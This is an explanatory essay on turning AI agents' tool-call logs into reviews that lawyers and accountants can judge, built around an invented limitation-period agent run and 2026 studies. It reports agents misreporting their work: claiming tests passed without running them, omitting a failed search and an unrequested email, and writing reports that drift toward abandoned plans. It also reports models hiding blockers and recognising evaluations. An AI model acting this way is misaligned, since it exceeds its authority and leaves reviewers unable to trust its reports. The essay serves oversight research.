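# Turning AI agents' action logs into something non-technical professionals can judge

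## What an agent's log records and what a professional has to judge

An AI agent is software that works on a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. A chatbot replies to a question with text, but an agent may open files, run searches, write a document and send it to someone before it replies. Each of these actions is a tool call. The language model inside the agent names a tool and supplies the details, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, includes emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction among its examples of what an agent can do.

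Professional offices have started to use agents for ordinary work. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) describes products for lawyers that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. A lawyer who supervises such a product is responsible for a chain of delegated decisions, whereas before she had a single answer to check. The reviewer is the person who must accept, correct or reject an agent's work. In a law firm or an accountancy practice, the reviewer may know the subject thoroughly but never have read a software log.

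When an agent runs, the surrounding software writes an action log, which lists the agent's tool calls and their results. The agent writes a stated plan, which says what it will do, before or while it acts, and a self-report, which is its closing message about what it did and what resulted. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of agents that write computer code, makes the same division. Because the agent does not write the log, a reader can check the plan and the self-report against it. In one session from the study, the agent reported that all the tests on its code had passed, but the log showed only text searches of the test files and no run of the tests.

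The log is only partly independent of the agent, though. When an agent sends an email, the software reliably records that the agent called the email tool with a certain text, but the agent wrote that text, and it may contain false statements.

Most users never open the log and instead see a trace, the account of the agent's steps that an interface shows them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a mixture of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. The interface's designers decide what to include, and the agent writes some of the text, so a trace can mix the machine record with the agent's own version of events.

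### An invented example

This example uses real law but a fictional firm, claim and log. On 1 April 2026, a partner in an English law firm asks an agent whether a client still has time to bring a contract claim. The seller delivered defective goods to the client's warehouse on 3 March 2020 and sent its invoice on 20 April 2020.

Section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980 allows six years from the date the cause of action accrued, which in contract usually means the date of breach. For defective goods, time runs from delivery. Both sides accepted this before the High Court in *Tullow Ghana Limited v Vallourec Oil and Gas France S.A.S* (2025), but they disputed whether "delivery" of some oil-well tubing meant loading it onto a ship or landing it in Ghana about a month later. That month could determine whether the claim for one batch was in time. The judge decided that delivery meant loading. The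 day of accrual normally does not count, a general rule that the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Matthew and others v Sedman and others* (2021). So the client's last day to sue was 3 March 2026, and the partner is asking 29 days too late.

The barrister Stacey's *Limitation* lists exceptions that could change that answer. A contract made by deed falls under a different section, and fraud, deliberate concealment, mistake or a claimant's disability can postpone the start of the limitation period. None of these exceptions applies here, and the parties never agreed to suspend the period.

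The agent's stated plan is to read the contract, find the date of breach, search the firm's two case-law databases and draft a note. The software then records this:

```
01 2026-04-01T09:02:11Z execute_tool dms.list_files   args={"matter":"4471-02"} result={"count":9}
02 2026-04-01T09:02:14Z execute_tool dms.read         args={"doc":"D-118","pages":"1-24"} result={"chars":61240}
03 2026-04-01T09:02:31Z execute_tool dms.find_dates   args={"doc":"D-118"} result={"p19":"2020-03-03","p22":"2020-04-20"}
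04 2026-04-01T09:02:40Z execute_tool date.add         args={"start":"2020-04-20","years":6} result="2026-04-20"
05 2026-04-01T09:02:42Z execute_tool date.diff        args={"from":"2026-04-01","to":"2026-04-20"} result=19
06 2026-04-01T09:02:49Z execute_tool caselaw_a.search args={"q":"limitation contract accrual","max":10} result={"n":10}
07 2026-04-01T09:03:05Z execute_tool caselaw_a.open   args={"id":"A-20931"} result={"chars":48112}
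08 2026-04-01T09:03:22Z execute_tool caselaw_b.search args={"q":"limitation contract accrual"} error.type=timeout ms=30000
09 2026-04-01T09:03:58Z execute_tool docs.create      args={"template":"file_note"} result={"doc":"D-131"}
10 2026-04-01T09:04:31Z execute_tool docs.write       args={"doc":"D-131","chars":2874} result="ok"
11 2026-04-01T09:04:36Z execute_tool dms.save         args={"doc":"D-131","matter":"4471-02"} result="ok"
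12 2026-04-01T09:04:41Z execute_tool mail.send        args={"to":"j.marsh","attach":"D-131"} result={"status":202}
```

Document D-118 contains the contract, the delivery note (page 19) and the invoice (page 22). The agent read it, found the delivery and invoice dates, took the invoice date as the date of breach and added six years to get 20 April 2026. It searched one case-law database and opened one case. A second database did not respond within 30 seconds, and the agent did not try it again. It then drafted a note stating that the claim was in time, saved it to the client's file and emailed it to a colleague, which nobody had asked it to do. Its self-report reads: "The claim is in time until 20 April 2026. I reviewed the contract, checked the case law and saved a note to the file."

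The work has three defects: the wrong date, the missing search and the unrequested email. The self-report repeats the wrong date as a finding and leaves out both the timeout and the email.

### Why the lines are hard to read

A twelve-line log is very short. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of an agent processing a loan application, which might make hundreds of calls. It puts the record of a long task at more than 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models work with), about the length of a novel.

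Even a twelve-line log is divided too finely for a lawyer. The partner would think of "working out when time ran out" as one task, but the log splits it across lines 02 to 05. The problem is worse with computer-use agents, which work through a browser or desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes logs in which every click, scroll and failed attempt has its own entry, and a string of page code appears where a person would have seen a web page.

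The log uses software engineering terms. The "202" in line 12 is a web server's code for a request that it has accepted. The "Z" after each time means Universal Time, so an email that went out at 10:04 by the partner's office clock, which was on British Summer Time, is logged at 09:04. Labels such as "execute_tool" and "error.type" come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which also has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. Common labels let engineers search and combine records from different products, but they don't help a reader who doesn't know what they mean.

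Most of the entries are also routine. Zhang and colleagues judged that only about a quarter of the steps in a set of web tasks mattered for checking the answer. In the example, the defects are in lines 04, 08 and 12, but the format doesn't distinguish those lines from the rest. A reader might notice the error in line 08, but agents often recover from errors, so an error alone is a poor guide to what went wrong. The defect in line 04 is harder to notice because the line records a success. The agent asked the date calculator for the date six years after 20 April 2020, and it correctly returned 20 April 2026.

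The partner would most like to know why the agent started from the date in line 04, but the log doesn't record the reason. Line 03 contains two dates and line 04 contains one of them, and whatever happened in between happened inside the model. The log also doesn't link the date in line 04 to page 22 of the bundle, so the partner has to notice that the digits match. *AgentTrails* (2026) treats this as a general fault of agent logs, which list steps in chronological order and rarely record which step depended on which.

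Some systems store the text a model produces between calls, which may include its reasons. OpenTelemetry makes recording a model's messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, so a firm that must protect client confidences might well leave recording off. Any recorded reasons are still the agent's own account, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanations may not faithfully reflect the process behind its behaviour.

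An agent's omissions are the hardest defects to find in its log. Line 08 records a failed search, but no entry records that the agent never tried again. To notice this, the partner has to remember that the agent planned to search two databases, then read to the end of the log without finding a later call to the second. *Atlas* (2026), which studies how researchers make sense of long agent runs, describes a similar problem with lines of work that an agent drops. They leave nothing in the finished product, so the reader has to search the intermediate entries for them. *Atlas* also argues more broadly that shortening a log would not be enough, because the order of events may not fit the reader's question.

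### Four judgments

The partner's question could be any of these:

- Is the result right?
- Was each action authorised?
- Was the method sound?
- Would I have done the same?

The log alone settles none of them. In each case she has to compare it with something else.

She needs the bundle and the law to judge the result. She could read page 19, count six years and see that the claim expired on 3 March 2026, so the note is wrong. She doesn't need the log for this, but it becomes useful when she wants to know where the error came from or what else it may have affected.

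The agent's authority depends on what she asked for and what the firm allows. Her request plainly covered reading the file and searching for cases. Drafting a note and saving it to the file are probably within the agent's authority too, but sending the email is not. The email tool worked, but this proves only that the agent had access to it, not that it had permission to use it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a tool history may show that a message went out without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted it or who can retract it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, of which 37 clearly described some form of monitoring or trace and only 17 clearly described the limits of the agent's authority. A single coder did the main classification, and public documents may leave out controls that exist in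 practice, so the figures are best read as a sign of what developers choose to write about.

Whether the agent's method was sound depends on professional standards. A competent lawyer would ask which event was the breach before counting from it. Counting from the date of breach is a requirement, a condition the result must meet, and the partner could have written it down in advance. The agent made an assumption, a choice that affects the result and that nobody specified, when it treated the invoice date as the date of breach. The missing search is also a weakness of method, but of a different kind. If the partner spots the timeout, runs the second search herself and finds nothing new, she will have fixed that weakness, but the date will still be wrong.

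Last, the partner compares the agent's approach with her own. This overlaps with judging its method, but the two differ because competent people work differently. She might have telephoned the client to ask when the goods arrived and never looked at the delivery note. She might also have searched only one database because she thought section 5 was clear enough. The agent's decision to stop after one would then match her own practice, even if the firm's guidance calls for two. A difference from her own approach is a reason to look more closely, as one participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treated it, but it does not show that the agent made a mistake.

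Small changes to the example pull the four answers apart:

| Version of the example | Result right? | All actions authorised? | Method sound? | Would the partner have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original run | No | No | No | No |
| The same run, but the goods in fact arrived on 20 April 2020 | Yes, by luck | No | No | No |
| The agent counts from delivery and searches both databases, but still sends the email | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except for the email |
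| The agent counts from delivery, searches both databases and sends nothing; the partner would have phoned the client for the date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent does the same careful work, but the delivery note has a misprinted date that would have misled the partner too | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the goods arrived on the invoice date, a reviewer who checks only results won't notice that the agent counted from the invoice instead of the delivery. The note is correct, so the partner approves it, and the agent may count from the invoice again on the next file.

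### Checking afterwards and supervising live

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The partner overrelies if she reads the self-report, finds it plausible and tells the client there are 19 days left to sue. The client may then pay for a claim that the seller can defeat with a limitation defence. The opposite mistake is to reject or redo work that was fine. A reviewer who distrusts everything will do this constantly and lose the time the agent was supposed to save.

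People who check an agent's steps as well as its answer can still miss an error. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. "Read the contract, work out the period, search the cases, write it up" also sounds reasonable, and it accurately describes the faulty run. The studies' participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. A partner knows far more about limitation than they would and might notice the problem with the date at once, but she may know much less about how agents go wrong.

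The timing of the partner's review matters as much as what she looks at. After-the-fact review means checking an agent's work once it has finished. This lets her spend her attention on something else while the agent works, which is why people delegate in the first place, and she can still correct the date and repeat the search afterward. But it is too late to fix the email, because her colleague already has a copy of the note with the wrong date, and correcting the version on file won't change his copy.

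Live supervision means watching, approving or steering an agent while it works. If the software had paused before line 12 and asked for approval, the partner could have stopped the email. The pause would not have revealed the wrong date unless the request also showed that the six years in the note were counted from the invoice. She could ask for a pause at every step, but the agent made twelve calls in two and a half minutes, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent.

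## What measurements of logs and agents' own reports show

Researchers can learn a good deal about logs and self-reports without asking anyone to read them, by counting how many log entries bear on the agent's answer and comparing the self-report with the log claim by claim. Two studies from 2026 did this on a useful scale, one for web tasks and the other for programming. Neither covered legal or accounting work, so a law firm can't assume their figures match its own error rates.

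### How much of a web agent's log bears on the answer

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much of a log a person needs to check an answer, as groundwork for HANSEL, their interface for checking finished runs. They took 96 runs by computer-use agents from two public test sets. Of these, 22 came from AssistantBench, which consists of slow information searches on the open web, and 74 came from Online-Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on particular websites. They dropped runs in which the agent gave no answer or never used the web, and tasks that had no single checkable answer.

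Two researchers went through every run separately and labelled each step. A step consisted of what the agent saw on the page, its reasoning about what to do next, the action it took and the immediate result. They labelled a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent arrived at its answer. That included:

- how the agent searched: its queries, filters, sort orders and pages of results
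- what it relied on: the facts, values or conditions that went into the answer

They excluded failed attempts, scrolling, homepage loads, pages blocked by a login or bot check, and retries that produced nothing new.

The agents took an average of 12.26 steps per run, and about a quarter of those steps (3.09) counted as evidence. The share was similar in the two test sets (22% and 26%). It was higher for pages, at 2.20 of the 5.18 visited (42%), because an agent might click and scroll many times on a useful page when only one of those actions mattered.

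The two researchers agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.803 for steps and 0.878 for pages, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. So people who study a run closely can mostly agree on which steps matter for checking the answer. But the labelling took about 20 hours, or about 12 minutes per run, and few partners would spend 12 minutes sorting a log before starting to check the work.

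Discarding the other three-quarters would also be a mistake, because the labelling rule concerns only whether the answer is right. In the invented example, the rule would keep the lines of the limitation agent's log where the agent found two dates and added six years to one of them. It would drop the timeout, which is a failed attempt, and the email to a colleague, which had no bearing on the answer, so a reader would not see two of the run's three defects.

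The agents were also fairly weak by current standards. Zhang and colleagues used runs from the best-performing model on each test set at the time, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which got about 40% of the tasks right. Newer agents may waste fewer steps, in which case more than a quarter of a log would matter.

### Three scores for comparing plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied what a person learns from reading only an agent's own report. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls in these sessions.

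To compare prose with lists of tool calls, the researchers translated all three records into sequences built from six action types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running a command or a test), NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing a task list or other agents) and OTHER. A language model first split the plans into single steps and the reports into single claims. The researchers checked 50 passages of planning by hand and found that 33 of the 171 steps the model had extracted were not in the text. The model's accuracy still passed the threshold they had set in advance.

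In a hypothetical example of how the scores work, an accountant asks an agent to reconcile a client's cash account, and the agent uses an old bank statement from the client's folder when it should have downloaded the current one.

| Record | What it contains | As action types |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Read the ledger, download the bank statement, write the reconciliation, run a balance check | READ, NETWORK, WRITE, EXECUTE |
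| Action log | Open the ledger, list the folder, open an old statement, write the reconciliation, edit it | READ, READ, READ, WRITE, WRITE |
| Self-report | "I read the ledger, downloaded the bank statement and wrote the reconciliation." | READ, NETWORK, WRITE |

**Divergence** measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is READ, WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A score of 0 means every planned step appears in the log in the planned order.

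**Omission** is the share of the log that the self-report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Each claim can match at most one action. The claims about reading and writing match one each, and the claim about downloading matches none. Two of the five actions are therefore matched, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

**Repair** measures whether the self-report looks more like the plan than like the log:

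repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ number of claims − LCS(report, log) ÷ number of claims

All three claims fit the plan in order, but only two fit the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the report is closer to what the agent intended than to what it did.

None of these scores measures whether the work was good. If a search that timed out counts as a search, the limitation agent's log contains every step of its stated plan in the planned order, so its divergence is 0 even though the date is wrong.

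### What the self-reports left out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate omission for 5,115 sessions. The mean was 0.906, so the average self-report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. In the median session, the share was closer to 5%.

The 9.4% figure is low in large part because logs are much longer than reports. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even if it fairly sums up a dozen edits ("I updated the tests"), so four claims can cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. The researchers accept that no useful report would list every action. The low figure is therefore not evidence that agents hide what they do, and a firm that asked its agents to raise it would get longer reports but not necessarily better ones.

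The score also gives every action the same weight, so an unreported deletion counts the same as an unreported file listing. The researchers found that 1,148 of the actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. A supervisor would want to know how often the reports mentioned those actions, which the omission score doesn't measure. In the limitation example, one sentence about the email would have improved the score by only a twelfth.

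A second test measured how much of the log a language model could reconstruct from the self-report alone. The researchers told the model to list the types of action that the report implied, and not to add others just because a competent agent would plausibly have taken them. They scored its list with F1, which combines the share of the listed actions that were right with the share of the real actions that the list captured. In the accounting example, the model would list READ, NETWORK and WRITE. Two of the three are right, and they cover two of the five logged actions, for an F1 of 0.5.

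The mean score in the real sessions was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log, and the median was 0.143. Length also affects the score, since a flawless list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. The test was lenient in one way, because the model only had to name the types of action. Knowing that an agent read something is not much use to a partner who needs to know whether it read the delivery note. A person who knows the work might infer more than the model did, but might also infer a routine check that the agent never made. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show which would happen more often.

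A thin report does not seem to serve even as a warning that something went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state in their abstract that omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. Their regression did find a link, but omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines, a difference too small to notice by reading a report.

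The false or unsupported claims seem to deserve more attention than the missing actions. Of the 20,641 claims, about 63% described an action, 5% described something the agent had not done, and the other 32% described an outcome, such as a bug being fixed. Readers most want to know about outcomes, but a log often can't confirm them.

One such claim came from the agent that reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project but had only checked which files had changed. Others gave totals, such as 39 modified files, that nobody could confirm from the few edits in the log. The researchers, who don't call these claims fabrications, suggest that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described and reported the result as though it had observed it.

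This is easier to catch in software because running a test is a tool call. If the log has no such call, the claim that the tests passed is unsupported. "The claim is in time until 20 April 2026" is also an outcome claim, but no single tool call would establish it. The limitation agent called a date calculator, and the calculator worked, so a check for missing actions would miss the bad legal advice even though it would catch the untested code.

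Nobody seems to have repeated the study outside programming, and the data may be hard to find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered GUI-Odyssey, a collection of recorded tasks on mobile devices, but it stores each step as an action type and screen coordinates, with no agent-written text to compare with those records. A firm that wants to make this comparison with its own files would have to keep the agent's plans and self-reports along with the logs.

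### Reports that drift towards an abandoned plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions that had both a recoverable plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents did not carry out an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. But the odds that the developer later had to correct the code did not change with divergence (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.74 to 1.35). This makes sense, because an agent that learns something new from the files ought to change its plan. A reviewer who treated the plan as a checklist would raise many false alarms.

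When agents departed furthest from their plans, their self-reports generally looked more like the plan than like the log of what they did. Across all sessions, though, reports didn't favour the plan on average. The median repair score, which is positive when a report is closer to the plan than to the log, was exactly zero, and 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records had a positive score. The score rose with divergence. The fitted value was 0.77 higher for a session that didn't follow its plan at all than for one that followed it completely, and the difference was almost as large after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three records.

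Part of this pattern is built into the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the report has at least as much in common with the log as with the plan, so the repair score can't be above zero. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the score can go. High divergence doesn't force the score to be positive, so the drift may well be real, but the slope makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

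The size of the effect also depends on how similarity is measured. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried another measure, the share of sessions with positive repair rose from 38.7% to 73.1%. They prefer the lower figure because the other measure penalises the comparison with the log simply because the log is long. With a median of four claims per report, either score can take only a few values.

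A report can have a positive repair score and still be true. Suppose an agent plans to read the ledger and then write the reconciliation, but writes the reconciliation first. The report "I read the ledger and wrote the reconciliation" is true, but it scores 0.5 for repair because it follows the planned order. An accountant might still care about the order, since a reconciliation written before anyone opened the ledger is suspect. The researchers say that their result concerns sequence, and that they can't tell whether it comes from a habit of telling coherent stories, from summaries that rely on the plan or from something else.

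A self-report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it. The partner might be reassured to read that the agent reviewed the contract and checked the case law, because it had said it would. But she would be just as reassured by an agent that skipped half the plan and reported all of it as done.

### An AI judge that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried something close to having a second model read the log and tell the partner which claims to believe. When a claim named a file or a command, a simple program searched the log for that name, and rules like this settled 45% of the verdicts. For most of the rest, a language model judged whether the session's actions supported the claim.

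The researchers then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its verdicts:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 45% by chance, given how often each answered "supported". Kappa, which is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, was (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455), or 0.185. The two people who labelled web steps for Zhang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.803, although their task was different and perhaps easier.

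The model's mistakes were mostly approvals of unsupported claims. It approved 37 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported, and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the human found supported. Fewer than half of its approvals matched the human's judgment, compared with almost four-fifths of its rejections. In this sample, a rejection was a decent reason to look at a claim, but an approval was very weak evidence that the claim was supported. Both shares wouldn't be exactly the same in everyday use, because the researchers drew the sample evenly across the model's types of verdict and the rules had already dealt with many of the easier claims.

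Some of the disagreement may come from the human coders. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report checking one coder against another. When they first coded the claims, they allowed a middle option, "partial", and 77% of the judgements fell into it, which suggests that many claims are hard for anyone to classify. Still, ordinary human error wouldn't obviously produce five times as many mistakes in the agent's favour as against it.

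The researchers report that the model marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but they sensibly conclude only that the true share is probably higher. They keep the omission figure, which also relies partly on the model's matches, arguing that a lenient judge can only make a report seem to cover more of the log than it does. That is true of leniency, but the rule of one action per claim has the opposite effect, so the 9.4% could be too high or too low.

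It is unclear why the judge was lenient. Language models sometimes favour text from similar models, and the models that extracted the plans and rebuilt the logs belonged to the same family as most of the agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich planned a comparison with an openly available model from outside that family but did not run it.

Because one AI judge failed, a firm can't assume that AI checking works, though a stronger model with better instructions might do much better. A firm that wants to use one model to check another would have to test it on its own files, compare the results with its own lawyers' judgement, and count wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections. Wrong approvals matter most because they give the partner a reason to stop looking, and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show how many there were.

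### Unmentioned obstacles

The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described that model as communicating more openly with users and, in one test, as three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate its own capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released two months later, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle blocking their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One test in the two models' safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is called "Blocker Deception".

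The limitation agent fails in this way with the second database. It hits an obstacle, carries on and delivers a note that looks finished, so the reader has no reason to suspect a gap. This failure differs from misstating one's capabilities, and a model can evidently improve on one while getting worse on the other. So a firm that has checked how honestly one version reports its work would need to check again when the vendor replaces it.

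In the same announcement, OpenAI reports adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. If this works for other tasks too, whoever sets up an agent can easily reduce omissions by telling it to report what it tried and could not do. Some omissions may remain, so a reviewer still can't assume that an agent met no obstacles just because it reported none.

The test results may also make the models look better than they are. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores from one model to the next as a sign of decline. This is his interpretation, not a measurement, but a model that recognises a test may well report its work more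 carefully there than in an ordinary office.

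## Ways to turn a log into something a reviewer can judge

A translation turns an agent's log, usually combined with other material, into something a lawyer can read. Most translations combine a few basic operations. The table lists seven operations, with a sample of what each might produce from the limitation agent's run.

| Operation | What it needs besides the log | Part of the limitation run in this form |
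|---|---|---|
| Drop routine steps | A rule for what counts as routine | Lines 03, 04, 06 and 07 only |
| Group steps into tasks | A way to tell where one task ends and the next begins | Read the file (01–02); work out the date (03–05); search case law (06–08); write and save the note (09–11); send it (12) |
| Restate steps in the profession's terms | Professional knowledge, and often the documents | "Took the invoice date, 20 April 2020, as the date of breach and added six years" |
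| Link each claim to its evidence | The self-report or finished note, and the documents | "In time until 20 April 2026": line 04, then page 22 of D-118, the invoice |
| List requirements and assumptions | The request and the firm's rules | Requirement: count from the date of breach. Assumption: the breach happened on the invoice date |
| Show what the agent did not find or do | Something to measure absence against, such as the stated plan | Second case-law database: one attempt, no response, no retry |
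| Compare the log with an expected procedure | A written procedure | Missing: second search. Added: email |

### Shortening, grouping and renaming steps

A person, a fixed rule or a language model labels each entry as routine or not, and the interface hides the routine ones. The rule determines what the partner sees. Zhang and colleagues' rule, which produces the lines in the table, drops the timeout and the email. A rule that also kept every error and every action that creates, changes or sends something would restore both, along with three routine lines about creating and saving the note. Both rules keep the line with the wrong date, but neither marks it as wrong.

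Grouping events is an old problem in process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations work from their software records. Business systems, like agents, record events in much finer detail than managers think in. *From Low-Level Events to Activities* (2019) describes a method that divides each record into sessions and treats each session as a single activity, using automatic clustering and visual displays. For agents, a language model can read the log and propose the groups.

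A group can hide a failure. "Search case law (06–08)" looks complete, although one of the two searches failed. An interface could fairly easily mark any group that contains an error. The email is harder to keep visible, because it stands out only if sending has its own group. A group called "write and deliver the note (09–12)" would hide it.

Groups of events also need names. *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques* (2016) points out that when software groups events automatically, it is unclear what to call the groups. Its method learns names from records whose low-level events already have higher-level labels. A language model can now produce a plausible name for any group, so the difficulty now is finding one that accurately describes the events.

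A restatement of a log is safest when it keeps the particulars of each action, such as the document, page and date. A lawyer would immediately see the problem in "Took the invoice date as the date of breach". "Identified the date of breach and calculated the limitation period" is smoother legal English, but it hides the error by presenting the agent's assumption as a finding. The log gives only a page number and a date, so the translator has to open page 22 to see that it is an invoice. Similarly, "reviewed the authorities" would overstate the work if the agent opened only one case.

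### Linking claims to evidence

A reviewer often starts from a conclusion and works backwards. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system for this kind of reading. It runs beside an unmodified agent, which was OpenAI's Codex in their prototype, and builds a graph with three layers:

- Trace Records, the captured messages, tool calls and results
- Evidence Nodes, which either group records that belong together, such as a command and its output, or stand for something the reviewer can open, such as a file or a plot
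- Workflow Nodes, which group the evidence into phases such as inspecting, executing, validating and claiming

Each link between nodes has a type. A piece of work may *use* a document, *produce* a file or *inform* a later step. A result may be *checked by* a test, and a finding may *support* a claim. An ordinary program extracts the Trace Records, so they don't depend on interpretation. A language model builds the other two layers and the links.

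In the limitation run, the partner could follow links from "in time until 20 April 2026" to the date calculation in line 04, then to the two dates in line 03 and the bundle. She would find an invoice where she expected a delivery note, and no "checked by" link anywhere on the path.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions. In one, an agent cleaned air-quality readings and reported the daily pattern of pollution. Its first script failed because a software component was missing, and the graph linked the failed command to the repairs, the successful second run and the finished tables. In the other, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and tested that too. In its final status, the agent reported one passing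 run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. The researchers did not test whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than without it.

An agent can also write the links itself as it composes its answer. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attach a record to every sentence. The record names the tool call the sentence is based on, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression (a faithful summary) or an inference. "The invoice is dated 20 April 2020" would be a quotation from the bundle, and "the claim is in time until 20 April 2026" would be an inference. A busy partner could sensibly read the inferences first.

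During training, the model received a reward only if its answer was correct and every link passed four checks: the record had the right format, the cited tool call existed, the cited evidence was authentic and the stated relation held. On 2,550 test questions about images, the model answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained to use tools without writing links. It also made fewer tool calls (3,486 compared with 4,949). Its links had an F1 score of 90.5% against reference links.

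That is a good technical result on a fairly easy form of the problem. The average answer in the dataset had 2.4 sentences and 2.56 links, far fewer than a legal memo would need. A language model wrote the reference links, and another helped filter them and judge traceability, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. The training also penalised tool calls that the answer never cited, which discourages waste. But a lawyer may need to know that a search found nothing, and the penalty encourages the agent to skip that search unless its answer reports the empty result.

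An accurate link can still mislead a reviewer who mistakes influence for support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. The invoice date influenced the limitation agent's answer but doesn't support it, because the limitation period runs from delivery. An interface could therefore correctly label the link "source", but not "support". Wang and colleagues also note that a view containing only support relations leaves out how the run unfolded, so very different runs can look the same. No claim in the self-report depends on the email, so a partner who only follows links from claims will never reach it.

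### Why an outcome needs a check

A reviewer can confirm from line 11 that the agent saved a note. Line 04 isn't enough to confirm the outcome claim that the client has until 20 April 2026, because the calculator would have accepted any starting date. To verify an outcome, the agent needs to take another action that could reveal an error, such as rereading the delivery note and comparing its date with the one used in the calculation. An outcome claim therefore needs links to both the action that produced it and the action that verified it.

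*DENSE* (2026) turns this into a writing rule, as part of a method for condensing an agent's run so that another agent can repeat the task more efficiently. The summarising model may record a value as a reusable fact only if a later action verified it, for example by rereading a file, running a test or comparing it with the instructions. Otherwise, the model must list the value among the open issues as an "unverified result". The rule is meant for summaries that agents read, but it would suit a partner just as well, because she would see that the limitation date was unverified.

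The translator still has to recognise a real check. Line 05 counts 19 days from 1 April to 20 April 2026. A careless translator might label this a check because it comes after the calculation and uses its result, but the count would have worked with any date, so it doesn't test whether the result is right.

### Requirements, assumptions and gaps

A person can write the requirements before the work starts, or software can extract them. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, an AI tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompts and system instructions and checks the agent's traces against them. It found violations that scoring the outcome alone had missed. A tool like this could catch the missing search if the instructions called for both databases. It would catch the email only if the instructions restricted sending email. The partner's request didn't mention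 email, so the firm would also have to supply its general policy.

Assumptions are harder to list because the instructions don't contain them. But a translator could look for places where the agent chose among several options, as with the two dates in line 03, and ask the partner about the choice. It would need to be selective, since even this short run contains many harmless choices, such as which note template to use. In a list of thirty assumptions, the partner could miss the important one almost as easily as in the log. An agent asked to list its own assumptions may also leave out the ones it didn't notice making.

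Software can show what the agent did not do by looking for failed calls with no later success and planned steps with no matching action. It can also test the agent's denials. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no logged action touched the named file. Under the same test, "I did not contact anyone" would fail because of line 12.

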